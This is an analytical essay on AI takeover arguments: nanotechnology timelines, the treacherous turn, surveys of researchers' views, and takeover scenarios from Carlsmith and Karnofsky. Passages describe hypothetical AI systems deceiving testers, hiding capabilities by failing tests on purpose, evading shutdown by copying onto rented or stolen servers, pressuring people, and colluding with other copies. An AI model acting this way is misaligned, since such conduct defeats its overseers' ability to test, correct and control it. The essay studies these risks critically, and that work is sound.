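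Experiments are harder to classify, because the need for them depends on what kind of intelligence the AI has. Physicists already know the equations that govern atoms and their bonds. A computationally unbounded AI could solve them exactly and skip many experiments, but an exact description of 100 interacting particles with two states each can require 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, which is too many for a physical computer. Chemists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against real materials. The two simulations of the germanium tool had success rates of 20% and 100%, which shows how much can depend on the approximation. One LessWrong commenter noted that an AI might need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that computing power.

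Even unlimited calculation can't supply facts about a particular laboratory. titotal's example is a careless colleague who has been contaminating the samples. An AI could suspect contamination much sooner than people would, but someone or something would still have to examine the samples.

Greater intelligence helps most with design. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that they raised this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures very well. This is a fair point against anyone who declares a problem of pure thought unsolvable. But AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it is also an example of design depending on earlier experiments.

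In a companion to the carbon study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool on bare silicon. When they pulled the tool back, either its bond to the carbon or the carbon's bond to the silicon could break. They calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to predict the result with confidence. The tool might also pull a silicon atom out of the surface. They therefore had to run the experiment, and the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts.

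They then designed a tool specifically for removing silicon. They replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon, which should hold silicon more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A better designer might have thought of this design sooner, but would still have needed to find out whether it worked.

### How much time intelligence could save

These obstacles determine how much faster a superintelligence could finish such a project. If design takes D years, and the project also needs n rounds of experiments that each take e years and have to follow one another, the total time is

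T = D + n × e

Suppose titotal's 60 years consisted of 31 years of design and 1,500 week-long rounds of experiments, which would take about 29 years. An AI that did all the design instantly would still need about 29 years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only 150 rounds, it would finish in about three years. Thinking faster reduces the design time, D, while choosing experiments better can reduce the number of rounds, n. A better-equipped laboratory can reduce the time per round, e, but someone has to build it first.

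Kokotajlo essentially replied to titotal that n and e could be small. He agreed that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce nanofactories within our lifetimes, but he was asking about a million superintelligences with a few years and a nation of obedient human workers. He guessed that they had about a 50% chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory, though probably not out of diamond. titotal doubted that they could even assemble the necessary laboratories in a year.

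Kokotajlo suggested spreading one's uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of research effort. As an illustration, he gave the first tenfold increase over what people have done a 5% chance of being enough, the next tenfold increase 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. The chance of success after k tenfold increases would then be

P = 1 − 0.95^k

A millionfold increase would give a chance of about 26%. Reaching 50% would take about 30 trillion times as much research as people have done. The 5% was only an example, and Kokotajlo admitted his 50% was a guess, but someone who accepts both numbers has to explain where so much research would come from. The amount of thinking might increase by that much, but the amount of laboratory work is much less likely to, at least on one planet in a few years.

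titotal asked why none of the obedient nation's people would warn anyone, and why an AI that could control them so completely would need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't assumed secrecy, or that the AI would develop nanotechnology before taking over. Without those assumptions, his forecast is more plausible, but it no longer supports Yudkowsky's argument, in which the AI gains its power through nanotechnology.

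An AI working in secret would have few chances to fail. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human scientists face a similar limit. He thinks they could work out how to align AI if they had a century and unlimited retries, but they will get only one attempt at the dangerous stage. He expects a superintelligence to need fewer attempts because it could learn from much less evidence. But as in his falling apple example, it would still lack any measurement that nobody had taken, however intelligent it was.

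Yudkowsky replied to titotal in November 2023 that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria instead of "diamondoid" ones, because the old term made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond mechanically. titotal responded that covalent bonds already hold together the molecules in every living bacterium, so the new term was even less informative. Very strong bonds can also make assembly harder, since a tool has to release whatever it puts in place. Another commenter, Muireall, explained that an AI choosing a softer material would lose the stiffness that is supposed to ensure each step succeeds. Without it, steps succeed only some of the time and the machines need ways to repair themselves, which makes them more like ordinary biology.

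### Sceptical theism and the treacherous turn

Defenders of the scenario sometimes say that critics can't judge what a superintelligence could do, because it would think of things that humans can't. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares a similar argument in Bostrom's work to one that sceptical theists make about God.

The argument concerns the problem of evil. Some suffering, such as that of a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire, appears to serve no purpose. Critics of religion infer that it probably has none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject the inference because they hold that people have no good reason to think they know all the goods that suffering might serve, and that God could have a reason beyond our understanding.

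Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's reply to people who want to test an AI in a closed environment before releasing it. Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. In both cases, someone wants to infer what a very powerful being is like from what people can observe, and the reply is that the being could have reasons or plans that people can't see.

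The consequences for evidence are easy to calculate. Say that an AI has a 50% chance of being safe, that a safe AI always passes the test, and that an unsafe one passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability that the AI is safe is

P(safe | pass) = 1 / (1 + q)

If an unsafe AI can fool the testers only 10% of the time, passing the test raises the probability that an AI is safe from 50% to 91%. If an unsafe AI can always fool them, the probability stays at 50%. The arbitrary-intelligence premise implies that it always can, so passing a behavioural test provides no evidence of safety.

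Bostrom adds that an AI could deliberately fail tests to hide how capable it was. Danaher observes that by this reasoning a dangerous AI might already exist, and that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz show in 2011, might be hiding its abilities. He thinks readers could treat this conclusion as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or accept it, in which case they should be more alarmed than Bostrom and stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but he asks people in the debate to say how plausible a scenario must be before an argument may rely on it.

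Neither response is necessary if q is between 0 and 1. Engineers also knew things about Watson besides its test results, such as how they had built it. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI could disguise its internal workings too. But an AI that becomes more capable gradually can't hide anything until it is able to deceive, and Bostrom accepts that there may be a brief moment when its makers could catch it. How much evidence people can trust therefore depends on how capable the AI already is, so an argument that doesn't specify that level can't show that tests are worthless.

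Danaher's parallel is about what an AI intends, but it applies equally to what an AI can do. He mentions an argument by the philosopher Rob Lovering that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, since all of them rely on claims about what God would or wouldn't do. The nanotechnology scenario has a similar weakness. If a superintelligence is too far beyond us for critics to say what it would fail to do, then Yudkowsky can't say what it would find easy either. Ignorance makes it reasonable to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't make success likely.

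### The chess-player reply

Yudkowsky and others have a good answer to the objection that they can't know what a superintelligence would do. An amateur playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, and would be as good as the grandmaster if he could, but he can still predict that he will lose. In the same way, people could expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win.

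Chess players can even put a number on this expectation. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. Nobody has to know anything about the moves, but the formula does rely on other knowledge. The ratings come from many earlier games, and everyone knows that it is possible to win from the starting position.

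Now give the grandmaster only a king and a bishop, against an amateur with a lone king. The grandmaster can't win, because no arrangement of those pieces is checkmate. Someone who knew the ratings but not the rules would confidently predict the wrong result. The chess reply therefore doesn't carry over directly to a task that may be impossible. If the task is to build a particular machine by a certain date, then

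P(success) = P(it is possible by then) × P(the AI finds a way, if it is possible)

A more intelligent AI is more likely to succeed at a task if the task is possible, but its overall chance of success can't exceed the chance that the task is possible. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore limits the chance that an AI will build a diamond-like factory to at most 80%, however intelligent the AI is, and titotal's limits it to at most 10%. Both estimates allow unlimited time, so the limit for a few years' work is lower.

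Kokotajlo gave a version of the reply that does concern technology, saying that people in the 19th century couldn't have guessed how to build many 20th-century machines but could have predicted that some of them, such as heavier-than-air flying machines, would arrive. But they had birds to show that heavy things can fly. Bacteria provide similar evidence that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but nothing comparable exists for a diamond factory. titotal added that someone in 1600 who thought flying machines were at least a century away would have been right, and that many ideas proved impractical for every one that worked.

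The chess reply works better for the general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Commenters on LessWrong argued about how much a failed example should count against that claim. One imagined Alice, who keeps warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbar. The commenter thought she might still be right, but that people should trust her prediction somewhat less. Another replied that the real theory was sabotage, and that ruling out the boilers changes very little because a saboteur who can't use them will look for something else.

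Who is right depends on why the example failed. If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 20% chance of success, its overall chance would be 89%, and ruling out one route would lower that only to 87%. But if that route failed because it required years of laboratory work that people would notice, the others might have the same problem. If each of the remaining nine had only a 5% chance, the overall chance would fall to 37%.

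Most of titotal's objections are of this more general kind. The difficulty of repairing a microscope tip on diamond is specific to one technology, but the need for slow experiments would hinder almost any plan to invent a new weapon in secret, though not plans that use only existing technology.

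## The "god scenario" and how many researchers believe in it

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), Michael Wulfsohn, who had worked with AI Impacts, worries that superintelligence takes up too much of people's thinking about AI risk, though he was writing mainly about his own thinking. People who argue about what a superintelligence could build agree that it deserves the attention it gets.

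In what Wulfsohn calls the god scenario, an intelligence explosion within a few decades suddenly produces a machine whose abilities exceed ours in ways we can't imagine or counter. The machine has complete power over humanity and will either save or destroy it. If asked, Wulfsohn would have given this scenario a probability of much less than 50%, but he kept thinking about it. Although he knew that people might keep control of a superintelligence, that human-level AI might take centuries, and that progress beyond it might be slow, these possibilities felt much less real to him.

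The scenario combines several claims, so it can be unlikely even if no single claim can be ruled out. Wulfsohn remembers being surprised that he couldn't rule out any of the main ones. Suppose there are five: an intelligence explosion happens, it is sudden, it comes within a few decades, people can't counter the result, and the machine gains complete power. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance.

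Wulfsohn says the idea gripped him because he liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly, had first read about superintelligence in a very engaging blog post, and was used to worrying about improbable but serious threats through his work. None of these reasons makes the scenario more likely. It gripped him less once he began to study AI safety as a global public good, which made him think concretely about other futures.

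He explained the change further in the comments under his essay. He had always imagined a machine with concepts that people could never understand, as animals can never understand mathematics. Later he took more seriously the possibility that a human could understand anything given enough time, in which case AI would have better memory and think faster but have no ideas permanently beyond us. He worried most about a future in which people keep control of AI and several world powers acquire it at about the same time. Existing institutions would then survive with all their problems, including the lack of any body that can enforce rules worldwide.

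### The harms Wulfsohn suggests

Wulfsohn thinks many people in AI safety have probably felt the same pull, and that it could cause pervasive errors in their decisions. But he says he has "no basis to conclude" that it has done so among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI safety. He also worries that the scenario, which strikes many people as bizarre, could divide AI safety researchers from everyone else and make it harder for politicians to fund or regulate the work. He adds that the scenario's appeal can also do good, since other people's enthusiasm drew him into the field.

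The evidence that the problem is widespread consists of a few people's accounts of their own thinking. One commenter on the essay had also focused almost exclusively on the god scenario for a while, probably because of Yudkowsky's writing. In a footnote to their work on chaos, Heninger and Johnson cite Wulfsohn and say that the possibility of superintelligence probably takes up too much of our thinking.

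Someone who gives the god scenario a 10% chance might reasonably spend half their time on it if they thought that work on it would do an unusual amount of good. As Shlegeris pointed out about worst cases in general, deciding what to concentrate on is different from deciding what to expect. Wulfsohn's complaint still holds because he had made no such calculation. The scenario influenced which ideas occurred to him and what he felt like working on, even though he could set it aside when he estimated probabilities.

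### One commenter's account of the field

Another commenter under Wulfsohn's essay said that most people who work on existential risk from AI don't believe an extreme version of the god scenario, and that many people on the edges of the field don't realise this. According to the commenter, those who do believe it are mostly associated with MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, though not everyone there does.

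This is one commenter's testimony, without figures, and it includes separate claims about what researchers believe, where those who believe in the god scenario work, and what outsiders think researchers believe. The commenter also thought that people hadn't tried hard enough to describe credible alternatives. Joe Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky and Katja Grace have since published risk arguments that require only much less capable AI. The alternatives therefore have serious defenders, but these publications don't show how many researchers agree with them.

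### What surveys and interviews asked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship in Cambridge.

Field asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This is a demanding standard, but it is similar to the threshold in step 1 of the basic risk argument and far below unlimited intelligence. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Among the results were:

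- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks.
- 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in "sufficiently advanced AIs".
- 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

None of the nine statements is about arbitrary intelligence. The one about sufficiently advanced AIs comes closest, but it doesn't specify how advanced they must be. A respondent could agree with it while imagining a machine slightly better than people or one with godlike powers. Safety researchers rejected the statement about turning AI off much more firmly than academics did, with an average rating of 1.29 against 2.93. But someone who doubts that people could always switch an AI off doesn't have to believe it would be very intelligent. It might have copied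 itself to other computers, or a hospital might depend on it.

Many respondents also knew little about the theory behind the god scenario. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the term. Their concern about catastrophe therefore can't be taken as agreement with the theory, and low concern may not mean that they considered the theory and rejected it.

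A second source, *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Human-level AI meant a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. The write-up cites a larger survey by AI Impacts, which also asked about human-level AI. The median estimate among 2,704 machine learning researchers was a 5% chance that such AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction.

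Seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer didn't raise every topic with every expert and warns readers not to count silence as disagreement. The share who accepted the story could therefore be anywhere from 41% (only those seven) to 88% (everyone except the two who rejected it).

A takeover story doesn't have to assume a godlike AI. Adam Gleave, one of the experts, answered the objection that an AI is only a brain in a vat by imagining an AI no more able than himself. A thousand copies, working constantly, would be a larger team than most academic departments. He guessed that no more than 100 people had built Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. He said a very smart AI with many copies could perhaps take over a continent, "even without superintelligence".

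Other experts described catastrophes that involve no takeover by a single machine. Gillian Hadfield feared that unreliable AI would destroy people's trust in banks and courts. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over if a government told it to, but called a plan that begins with an AI ordering proteins for building nanofactories "really weird".

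Some experts did support components of the god scenario. Four thought a very fast transition to superintelligence likely, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the change from near-normal life to superhuman AI running amok would take less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected a transition of several months to a couple of years. The two who discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control both thought one was more likely. But the interviewer never asked about all the components together, and someone who expects rapid progress may still expect people to control the result.

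### How far this supports the commenter

Field's survey and the interviews are consistent with the commenter's claim that most researchers reject the extreme scenario, but they don't establish it. Neither included questions about how capable an AI would have to become before people lost control, or whether it would have any limits.

The interviews also included no one from MIRI. The interviewer approached some of its staff, but none was available. *Big Picture AI Safety* calls this especially problematic because many of the experts criticised MIRI. If most believers in the god scenario work at MIRI, a sample without its staff will contain few of them.

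A better question put to Field's ten safety researchers wouldn't have settled the matter either. Suppose a quarter of all safety researchers believed in the god scenario. The chance that ten picked at random would include no believers is

0.75^10 ≈ 0.056

or about 6%. So even if all ten had rejected it, a sizeable minority of the field might still have held it. Field also warns that views change fast enough to make surveys from a few years earlier unreliable, and both his answers and the interviews are older than the AI systems of 2026.

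The claim that outsiders misjudge the field has slightly better support. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought that people outside the field might not realise how divided it is. Nine of the 17 said that the case for AI risk relied too much on theoretical arguments such as those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and four said that some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views. These complaints suggest that the best-known advocates are not typical. But showing that outsiders are wrong about the field would require asking them what they think researchers believe and comparing their answers with the researchers' own.

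### How much ability MIRI assumes

MIRI set out its position in *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, written mostly by Rob Bensinger. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. As a lower bound, it compares such an AI to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal human speed.

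MIRI says that an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than humans would make roughly two hundred years of scientific progress every week (10,000 weeks is about 192 years). It then concedes that developing technology takes tests as well as thought. Similarly, a car that drove 100 times faster wouldn't let anyone shop for groceries 100 times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store.

The concession matters more than MIRI's figure suggests. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on tests, and suppose these take as long for the AI as for people. Thinking 10,000 times faster then speeds up the whole project by a factor of

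S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/10,000)

If tests take 10% of the time, S is about 10, so a week of the AI's work produces ten weeks of progress. If they take 1%, a week produces nearly two years of progress. To produce two hundred years of progress in a week, tests would have to take almost none of the time.

MIRI replies that a fast thinker would change its methods. Google's programmers test several designs a day, but the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. Every test would seem slow to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than ours, so it would plan every project the way engineers plan a space probe. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. This is a reason to expect f to fall, though MIRI doesn't estimate how far.

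In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence must, in every cognitive domain, be either far better than all humans or as good as possible. He says that superintelligences are "still bounded" and "not omnipotent", but repeats his warning that a limit can still be very high.

In place of omnipotence, he asks for two kinds of efficiency compared with humans. A superintelligence should make no error in its estimates that a person could predict. It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but nobody should be able to say that its estimate will be 10% too low. It also shouldn't follow a plan when a person can think of a better one. If U measures how well an outcome fulfils the AI's goals, people should doubt that it will choose plan π₀ whenever they can see a plan π₁ such that

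E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

where E is the average result they expect from each plan.

This condition is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the AI cares only about escaping from a laboratory, and the best plan anyone can think of has a 1% chance of working. The condition implies that the AI will find a plan at least that good, but not that it will escape. The claim that it would very probably escape needs a further argument that much better plans exist and that the AI could find them.

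Yudkowsky also writes that most alignment problems should first appear before AI becomes fully superintelligent. In his view, assuming superintelligence is usually enough to raise a problem but rarely necessary, and he wants researchers to name the particular ability that causes each one. Critics of the arbitrary-intelligence premise ask for something similar.

### What the book adds

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the argument for a wider audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes their central claim, which covers any artificial superintelligence built with methods and an understanding of AI remotely like today's. The claim doesn't specify any level of ability beyond superintelligence.

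Their online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, answers its own title with "Very smart". It argues that machines could get near the limits that physics sets on thinking, and estimates the available speed as follows:

1. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second.
2. The fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second, so a transistor can switch ten million times in the time between two firings.
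3. Suppose that reproducing the work of a single firing takes 1,000 switches, one after another.
4. A machine could then think about 10,000 times faster than a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard 1,000 as a generous allowance. Their calculation is an argument about how much room there is for thinking faster than a brain does. They don't offer it as a way to simulate a brain, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. It also doesn't show that a fast mind would have better ideas, or that its tests would go any faster.

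The supplement then claims, much more modestly, that an AI strongly superior on only one or two dimensions might still gain a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples without having different brains. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people should stop trusting an AI at a fairly low level of capability. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to their book, they argue that solving the alignment problem would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until someone had solved the problem.

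The modest claim doesn't fully support the book's title. According to the supplement, an advantage in one or two abilities "may suffice", which is enough to make the danger worth taking seriously, but "Everyone dies" is a claim of near certainty. To justify the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that AI would have a much larger advantage or give a strong reason to think that a small one would grow, and they argue for both.

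MIRI therefore rejects unlimited intelligence, but its view comes close to the god scenario as Wulfsohn described it, so the commenter was right about where to look for believers. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage very quickly. It would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

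### Whether reviewers describe the argument correctly

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that greater intelligence and speed lead directly to "omnipotent control". It objects that markets, societies and ecosystems can't be predicted by brute force, so an AI trying to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainties as human planners.

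This misdescribes how the two authors define superintelligence. Yudkowsky denies that a superintelligence is omnipotent, and MIRI admits that experiments would slow it down. Both authors also knew of the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, which the *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists among the questions that the book answers. An AI also wouldn't need to predict a market perfectly to do better in it than its human competitors.

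Still, Reason has a point about how MIRI writes. *The Problem* says that a superintelligent adversary *will* hide its abilities and *will* make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike. It also warns that people defending against such an AI could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. MIRI never names a task important to a takeover that the AI would fail at. A reader could understandably conclude that the AI always wins, at least against people. The fairer criticism is that MIRI states a minimum for the AI's abilities but no maximum, then writes confidently about a contest whose result depends on that maximum.

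Reason also objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Google Maps predicts how long a commute will take but can't drive the car. If steering is part of the definition, Reason argues, every intelligent system is dangerous by definition. This objection would matter if the definition were the only reason to expect AI to act, but MIRI also argues that companies want systems that can pursue long projects, which requires a machine to persist when something gets in its way. That argument could be mistaken, but it doesn't follow from a definition or require AI to be omnipotent.

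Other reviewers raise different objections. The Spectator says the book contains "third-rate sci-fi", a criticism of its scenario and style. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, an objection that applies however intelligent the AI is. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accurately describes the book's subject as AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

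The review *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible, but argues that the book's arguments are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%. It proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it wanted. This is much like Yudkowsky's omnipotence test. The reviewer thinks that most humans would fail the test and that the first powerful AI systems don't have to pass it.

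Instead, developers would start with an AI they could trust on research tasks that take a human expert a year. They would ask it to build a successor that people could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. After ten doublings, the tasks would take an expert about 1,000 years. No system in the chain would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

The plan replaces one huge jump in ability with many small ones, so its success depends on how reliable each step is. If each of ten steps has an independent 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the whole chain has about a 90% chance of success, which falls to about 60% if each step has a 95% chance. One commenter objected that the first step already assumes a solution to alignment, since someone has to build the original trustworthy system. The critic answered that this system needn't be much smarter than people. They disagree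 about an AI of roughly human ability, so assuming a more intelligent one would not help settle the question.

### A scenario nobody had written down

Critics of the god scenario have sometimes attacked a position that few people have stated. Heninger and Johnson, for example, used chaos theory to dismiss a story in which a boxed AI's single remark leads to deadly nanofactories. In a footnote at AI Impacts, they admit that they hadn't found an example of the story in writing and were relying on "oral tradition". They also say that few people would change their minds about AI risk if the story turned out to be impossible.

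The footnote is unusually honest, and it should affect how much weight readers give to the refutation. Heninger and Johnson show that the plan wouldn't work, but few people rely on that story, so refuting it doesn't weaken most of the case for AI risk. The best-known written scenario, in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, also ends in deadly nanotechnology but doesn't depend on predicting how a long chain of people will react.

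In a discussion at the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader asserted that a sufficiently intelligent AI would simply create a perfect simulation of any complex system and predict its outcome. Another disagreed, saying that superintelligence means being as much smarter than a human as a human is than a squirrel, and that chaos limits all three. So Heninger and Johnson were arguing against a view that at least one person has expressed. But an anonymous comment is poor evidence of what researchers believe, whether it comes from a believer in unlimited intelligence or from someone who says that such believers are rare.

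### What follows if few researchers believe it

If the commenter is right, journalists and politicians who judge the field by the god scenario have the wrong picture of it. They may dismiss a researcher's worry about a thousand copies of a human-level program because they think the worry depends on a machine with godlike powers. Researchers can prevent this by saying how capable an AI has to be for their argument to hold.

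The number of researchers who believe in the god scenario has much less bearing on whether it is true. Experts' doubts would be some evidence against the scenario if they had considered it carefully, but nobody in these studies asked them to. The number of believers has no bearing on the design test, because an engineer can check a safeguard against a much more intelligent AI without expecting anyone to build one.

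Wulfsohn's worry about attention is harder to dismiss, because even a useful test can take time from other work. This matters less if work on the god scenario also helps in less extreme ones. The commenter under his essay thought most credible alternatives had similar technical and social solutions. An AI that reliably accepts correction would be valuable whether it was slightly or vastly more intelligent than people. But it would do little about the future that worried Wulfsohn most, in which several rival governments each have powerful AI that does exactly what they tell it to.

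## Risk arguments that assume only human-level or modestly superhuman AI

Several writers have argued that AI could end human control of the future without being much more intelligent than people. In their arguments, AI systems overcome human opposition through advantages such as their large numbers, their speed, or the control that people give them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could gain from power over people. They could still be worse than people at many other tasks.

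Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build these systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth between them.
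5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. This doesn't require a dramatic change of mind about any one premise, because the overall probability is the product of six numbers:

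P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If all six premises were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 61% for the overall probability to be 5%, or about 68% for it to be 10%. Someone who gave each premise 90% would reach 53%, and someone who gave each 50% would reach less than 2%. Readers who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree greatly about the conclusion.

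In other versions of the argument, the fifth premise assumes a far more intelligent machine. Carlsmith counts the combined power that many systems gain, so no single system has to defeat humanity. He also puts less weight than some earlier writers on sudden leaps in ability. He is wary of the common argument that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

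### How many copies the hardware could run

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and asks what would happen if they wanted to and worked together. Each system in his example has no body but can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

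Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and Karnofsky's estimate depends on this difference. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. These figures are based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for human-level AI arriving around 2036. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, of running time. With as much computation as training took, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and their number might reach billions.

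The number that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If F is the number of operations used in training, r is the number that a copy needs each second, and T is the length of training in seconds, the same hardware can run

N = F / (r × T)

copies at once. If training took a year, N is about 317 million. If it took only 100 days, the hardware must have been faster, and N is about 1.2 billion.

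This calculation leaves out memory. José Luis Ricón raises the problem in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, published a few weeks later, using the language model GPT-3 as an example. He supposes that OpenAI trained it on 1,024 processors, each able to do about 28 trillion operations a second. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so on operations alone the processors could run about 83,000 copies, each producing a token a second. (Ricón gives 125,000, but his inputs lead to the lower figure.) However, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes of memory, and the processors have only about 33,000 gigabytes in total, so Ricón concludes that they could run about 90 copies.

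Ricón's estimate is probably too low, because one copy of a model in memory can handle many conversations at once. Suppose each conversation needs 10 gigabytes of its own, and 64 processors share each copy of GPT-3. Those processors have 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves room for 169 conversations once the model is loaded. The whole cluster could then support about 2,700. If each conversation counts as a separate worker, that is 30 times his estimate but only a thirtieth of the estimate based on the number of operations.

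If memory limited Karnofsky's AI to the same extent, his 317 million copies would fall to about 10 million, or to about 360,000 using Ricón's method of counting. Neither figure is a forecast, because hardware in the 2030s may have a different balance of memory and speed. A smaller population might also do nearly as much work, because each copy could use the spare processing power to think faster. The estimate of several hundred million copies is best understood as the total work available, measured in years of human-level thought.

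Ricón still accepts the essence of Karnofsky's argument. He thinks one capable system with enough speed and memory would be dangerous no matter how many copies existed.

### Switching off and working together

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop a population of hostile AI systems by switching off the computers, because the systems would try to get hold of machines that people couldn't easily shut down. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or make it look as if a company's own servers were still doing the company's work. They could then use these computers to make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons. Keeping the number of AI systems small might not be enough either, since one that escaped could copy itself onto rented or stolen hardware.

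All of this requires the AI systems to cooperate without anyone finding out in time. Coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another, and AI systems might have the same difficulty. Suppose each participant in a plot has an independent 0.1% chance of giving it away. A plot with 1,000 participants then has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one with 10,000 has almost no chance.

But copies of one model aren't independent in this way. They will tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so they might all join a plot or all refuse. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore more plausible if most of the world's AI systems are copies of a few models. Those copies would also be poor at guarding against one another. He thinks that a balance of power between companies or governments offers little protection if their AI systems side with each other against people. His example assumes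 that they do, but we can't infer from the number of AI systems whether real ones would.

### Using as few premises as possible

Ricón began his essay because he found the usual takeover scenarios hard to assess. They relied on advanced nanotechnology, AI that rapidly improves itself, or an ability to talk anyone into anything, and he suspected that all three might run into physical limits. He proposes that an argument should use only the premises its conclusion needs. So he assumes that none of these abilities is possible and asks whether AI would still be dangerous.

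He still assumes fast reactions, perfect memory and better-than-human planning. As an illustration, he imagines that everyone at Google can communicate by telepathy, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than normal. He believes this "Google Borg" could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

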